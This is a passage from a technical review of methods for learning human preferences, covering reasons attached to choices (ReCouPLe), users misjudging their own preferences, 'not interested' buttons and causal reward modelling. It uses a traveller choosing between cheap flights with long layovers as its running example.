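On the picking task with the cubes' colours swapped, ReCouPLe raised accuracy from 54.0% to 82.0%. Accuracy was still 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons, and varying the wording of the reasons raised it to 86.7%.

Part of this improvement came from a second task that Hwang and colleagues included in ReCouPLe's training, in which the larger cube was always blue instead of red. Training on both tasks without reasons raised accuracy to 60.0%, so the reasons account for 22 of the 28 points. That gain probably also depended on the second task, since a reason that applies to both a large red cube and a large blue one helps the learner separate size from color.

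The reasons were synthetic. In this test, a program wrote the same correct explanation for every choice, naming the only thing that mattered. Hwang and colleagues list noisy or expensive reasons as a limitation, along with the lack of tests on a physical robot.

### When the reason leaves out the cost

People who explain why they accepted something usually mention the benefit. The traveller would say she took the $300 flight because it was cheap, and would see no need to add that she disliked the wait. ReCouPLe's equality loss treats the two flights as equally good apart from the reason she gave. Since their layovers differ by four hours, they can be equal only if layover time has zero weight, which would mean she didn't mind the wait.

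Peng and colleagues' swapping has the same effect. Her actual choice was a flight saving $200 with a four-hour layover over a full-fare nonstop. Swapping the layovers creates a second comparison, in which she is assumed to prefer a nonstop saving $200 to a full-fare flight with a four-hour layover. She does prefer it, but the learner counts both comparisons equally, so treating layovers as good or bad worsens the fit to one comparison more than it improves the fit to the other. The best weight on layovers is therefore zero, whatever the weight on savings.

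An assistant that learned from this reason would therefore go from seeking layovers to ignoring them, as it did when the designer fixed the sign. In the cube experiment, zero was the right answer because nobody cared about the colour. The 82% accuracy is evidence that reasons help a learner discard irrelevant features, but not that they help it recognise a cost.

The published methods offer two partial solutions. In Peng and colleagues' full method, the learner also asks about each feature, so the traveller's answer about layovers would bring the weight back below zero. Hwang and colleagues' looser version of ReCouPLe replaces the equality loss and requires only that the stated reason account for more of the difference between two recordings than everything else does. For a booking explained by price, this correctly favours a lower weight on layovers, but it would equally favour a lower weight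 on a free meal that the traveller enjoyed and didn't mention. The looser version was also much less accurate on the picking task, at 63.3%.

A simpler fix would be to ask people why they refuse an option. Someone who turns down a $400 flight with a four-hour layover will probably say that the wait was too long. That answer identifies something she minded, whereas her reason for accepting a flight would identify what she wanted. None of these studies compares the two kinds of reason.

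### Do people know why they choose?

All of this assumes that people can report their reasons accurately. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that. Fifty people who regularly handle email at work each compared 15 pairs of imaginary emails and chose which one they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The 16 emails covered every combination of four features: urgency, the effort of writing a reply, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine.

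Afterwards, the participants ranked urgency as the most important feature, with an average rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18. But in their choices, effort had a correlation of about 0.60 with how strongly they preferred help with an email, while the correlation for urgency was about zero.

Lai and colleagues then predicted the 750 choices with three sets of fixed weights.

| Basis for the weights | Weight on urgency | Weight on effort | Accuracy |
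|---|---|---|---|
| What people said | 40% | 30% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| What people chose | 0% | 55% | 61.3% |

Using what people said predicted their answers slightly less accurately than ignoring it, and none of the three methods did much better than always guessing the more common answer, which was right 55.2% of the time. The weights based on choices also had an advantage, because Lai and colleagues derived them from the same set of comparisons.

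The timing of the question seems to matter. Participants mentioned urgency in about 20% of the reasons they gave right after each choice, but 66% of participants mentioned it when they looked back at the end. This favours ReCouPLe's approach of collecting a reason with each comparison over a settings page that asks people what they generally care about. Even so, urgency was the most common reason people gave right after a choice, and a learner that projected onto it would have learned the wrong thing.

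Participants in this study misjudged how much each feature influenced them. The study did not test whether they also got the direction of that influence wrong, which is the important question for accepted costs. The traveller may have no idea whether an hour is worth $30 or $60 to her and still be certain that she would rather not wait. Asking people about direction is therefore probably safer than asking them about importance.

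Lai and colleagues conclude that designers should learn from behaviour instead of asking people to state their preferences. Their results support doing this by asking people to make well-designed choices. The choices they analysed came from an experiment that varied all four features independently. A traveller's ordinary bookings don't vary the features this way, so a passive record of behaviour would be less useful.

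### A button for "not interested"

Feeds often collect a signal that takes less effort to give, through a button that tells the system to show less of something. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) analyses why a little extra effort can be so useful. In the model, a deliberate part of the user's mind decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive part decides for how long. The platform is optimised for long engagement, so it recommends tempting items unless users give it a reason not to.

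Imagine someone who opens a music service at work. Calm music is worth 10 to her, and songs by a favourite singer, which distract her, are worth 8. She listens to the singer for twice as long. Without a button, the only way to steer the service is to skip the singer's songs and lose the 8 she would have got from each. The sacrifice is worthwhile only if she cares enough about future recommendations. Shirali measures this by how many steps ahead she effectively looks:

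steps needed without a button = r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer)) = 10 / 2 = 5

With a button that costs her c to press, the requirement falls to

(r(calm) − q × r(singer) + c) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

where q is the time she spends on calm music divided by the time she spends on the singer, here 0.5. If pressing the button costs her 1, she needs to look (10 − 4 + 1) / 2 = 3.5 steps ahead. She can keep listening to some of the singer's songs because the button, not her refusal, now tells the service what she wants.

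These formulas describe users whose tastes are too uncommon to shift the recommendations without a real sacrifice. The work is entirely theoretical and assumes that people know their own rewards and that the platform understands how each type of user behaves.

It is also about temptation rather than accepted costs, but the traveller has the same trouble making herself understood, because she can show that she dislikes layovers only by refusing a flight she would rather take. A button marked "booked despite the layover" would let her keep the cheap ticket and still report that she dislikes the layover. A general "not interested" button would be less useful because it would not identify the wait as the problem.

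### Separating causes without asking

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to remove misleading features using only ordinary comparisons from people. Their method, CausalRM, divides a language model's internal representation of an answer into two parts, and the reward depends only on the part they call causal. A second predictor estimates people's choices from the other part, and training changes the representation to make those estimates fail. Anything that helps predict people's choices should therefore end up in the causal part. Another loss requires the two parts together to preserve the original information.

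To test CausalRM, the researchers added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of all answers in the test data. Compared with unaltered data, accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points for an ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. On mathematics problems, CausalRM's scores barely changed with the length of the answer. Models trained on its rewards solved 74.0% of the familiar types of problem, compared with 67.8% for models trained on the ordinary reward.

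The experiment gives the learner many exceptions to learn from, unlike the traveller's usual route, which has none. If the researchers added the opening independently to each answer, about 32% of the training pairs had it on both answers or on neither, and another 4% had it only on the rejected answer.

Accepted costs also don't fit CausalRM's definition of a misleading feature. Layover hours strongly predict the traveller's bookings and also influence her decisions. The method would therefore likely keep them in the causal part, where their weight can take whatever sign fits the data. No method that uses only her choices on that route can do better.

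Ignoring length may not be the right goal either. If readers put up with long answers for the information in them, then the shorter of two answers with the same information should score slightly higher. A score that ignores length is better than one that rewards padding, but it doesn't account for the reader's time.

### What each method requires

The methods differ mainly in what the person has to do and which source of error they address. The table includes three methods from earlier sections: control functions, scene edits and the separate estimation of reward and value.

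| Method | What the person has to do | What it can correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting choices | Answer extra comparisons | Costs and benefits that always occur together | The question must hold the benefit fixed |
| Questions about each feature | Say which value she prefers | The sign of a known cost | Slow with many features |
| Reasons for choices | Add a short explanation | Irrelevant features | May set an unmentioned cost to zero |
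| "Not interested" button | Make a small extra effort | Engagement mistaken for approval | Does not identify the feature |
| Fixed sign | Nothing | Positive weights on costs | Wrong for people who want the cost |
| Worst-case planning | Nothing | Harmful action on uncertain weights | Avoids unfamiliar benefits |
| CausalRM | Nothing beyond ordinary comparisons | Irrelevant features with some exceptions in the data | Cannot separate features that never vary apart |
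| Control function | Nothing | Hidden benefits | The designer must find an instrument |
| Scene edits | Move objects until the motion is acceptable | Several changes in one correction | Does not measure the trade-off |
| Separate reward and value | Answer many comparisons | Means mistaken for ends | Slow when future benefits are large |

A direct comparison has one advantage that the table does not show. When the assistant describes both flights, it has an exact record of the traveller's options and what she knew about them. This prevents errors about sold-out flights and misleading websites, which adding a sentence to an old booking would not correct.

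Questions still take up her time, and she will soon stop using an assistant that interrupts every booking. It can save most of its questions for cases where the answer matters. Before booking a flight, the assistant can score it under each set of weights that fits her past choices. If the scores agree, as they do on her usual route, it doesn't need to ask. If a nine-hour layover scores 1.8 under some weights and −0.7 under others, one question about two flights at the same fare is likely to be worth the interruption.
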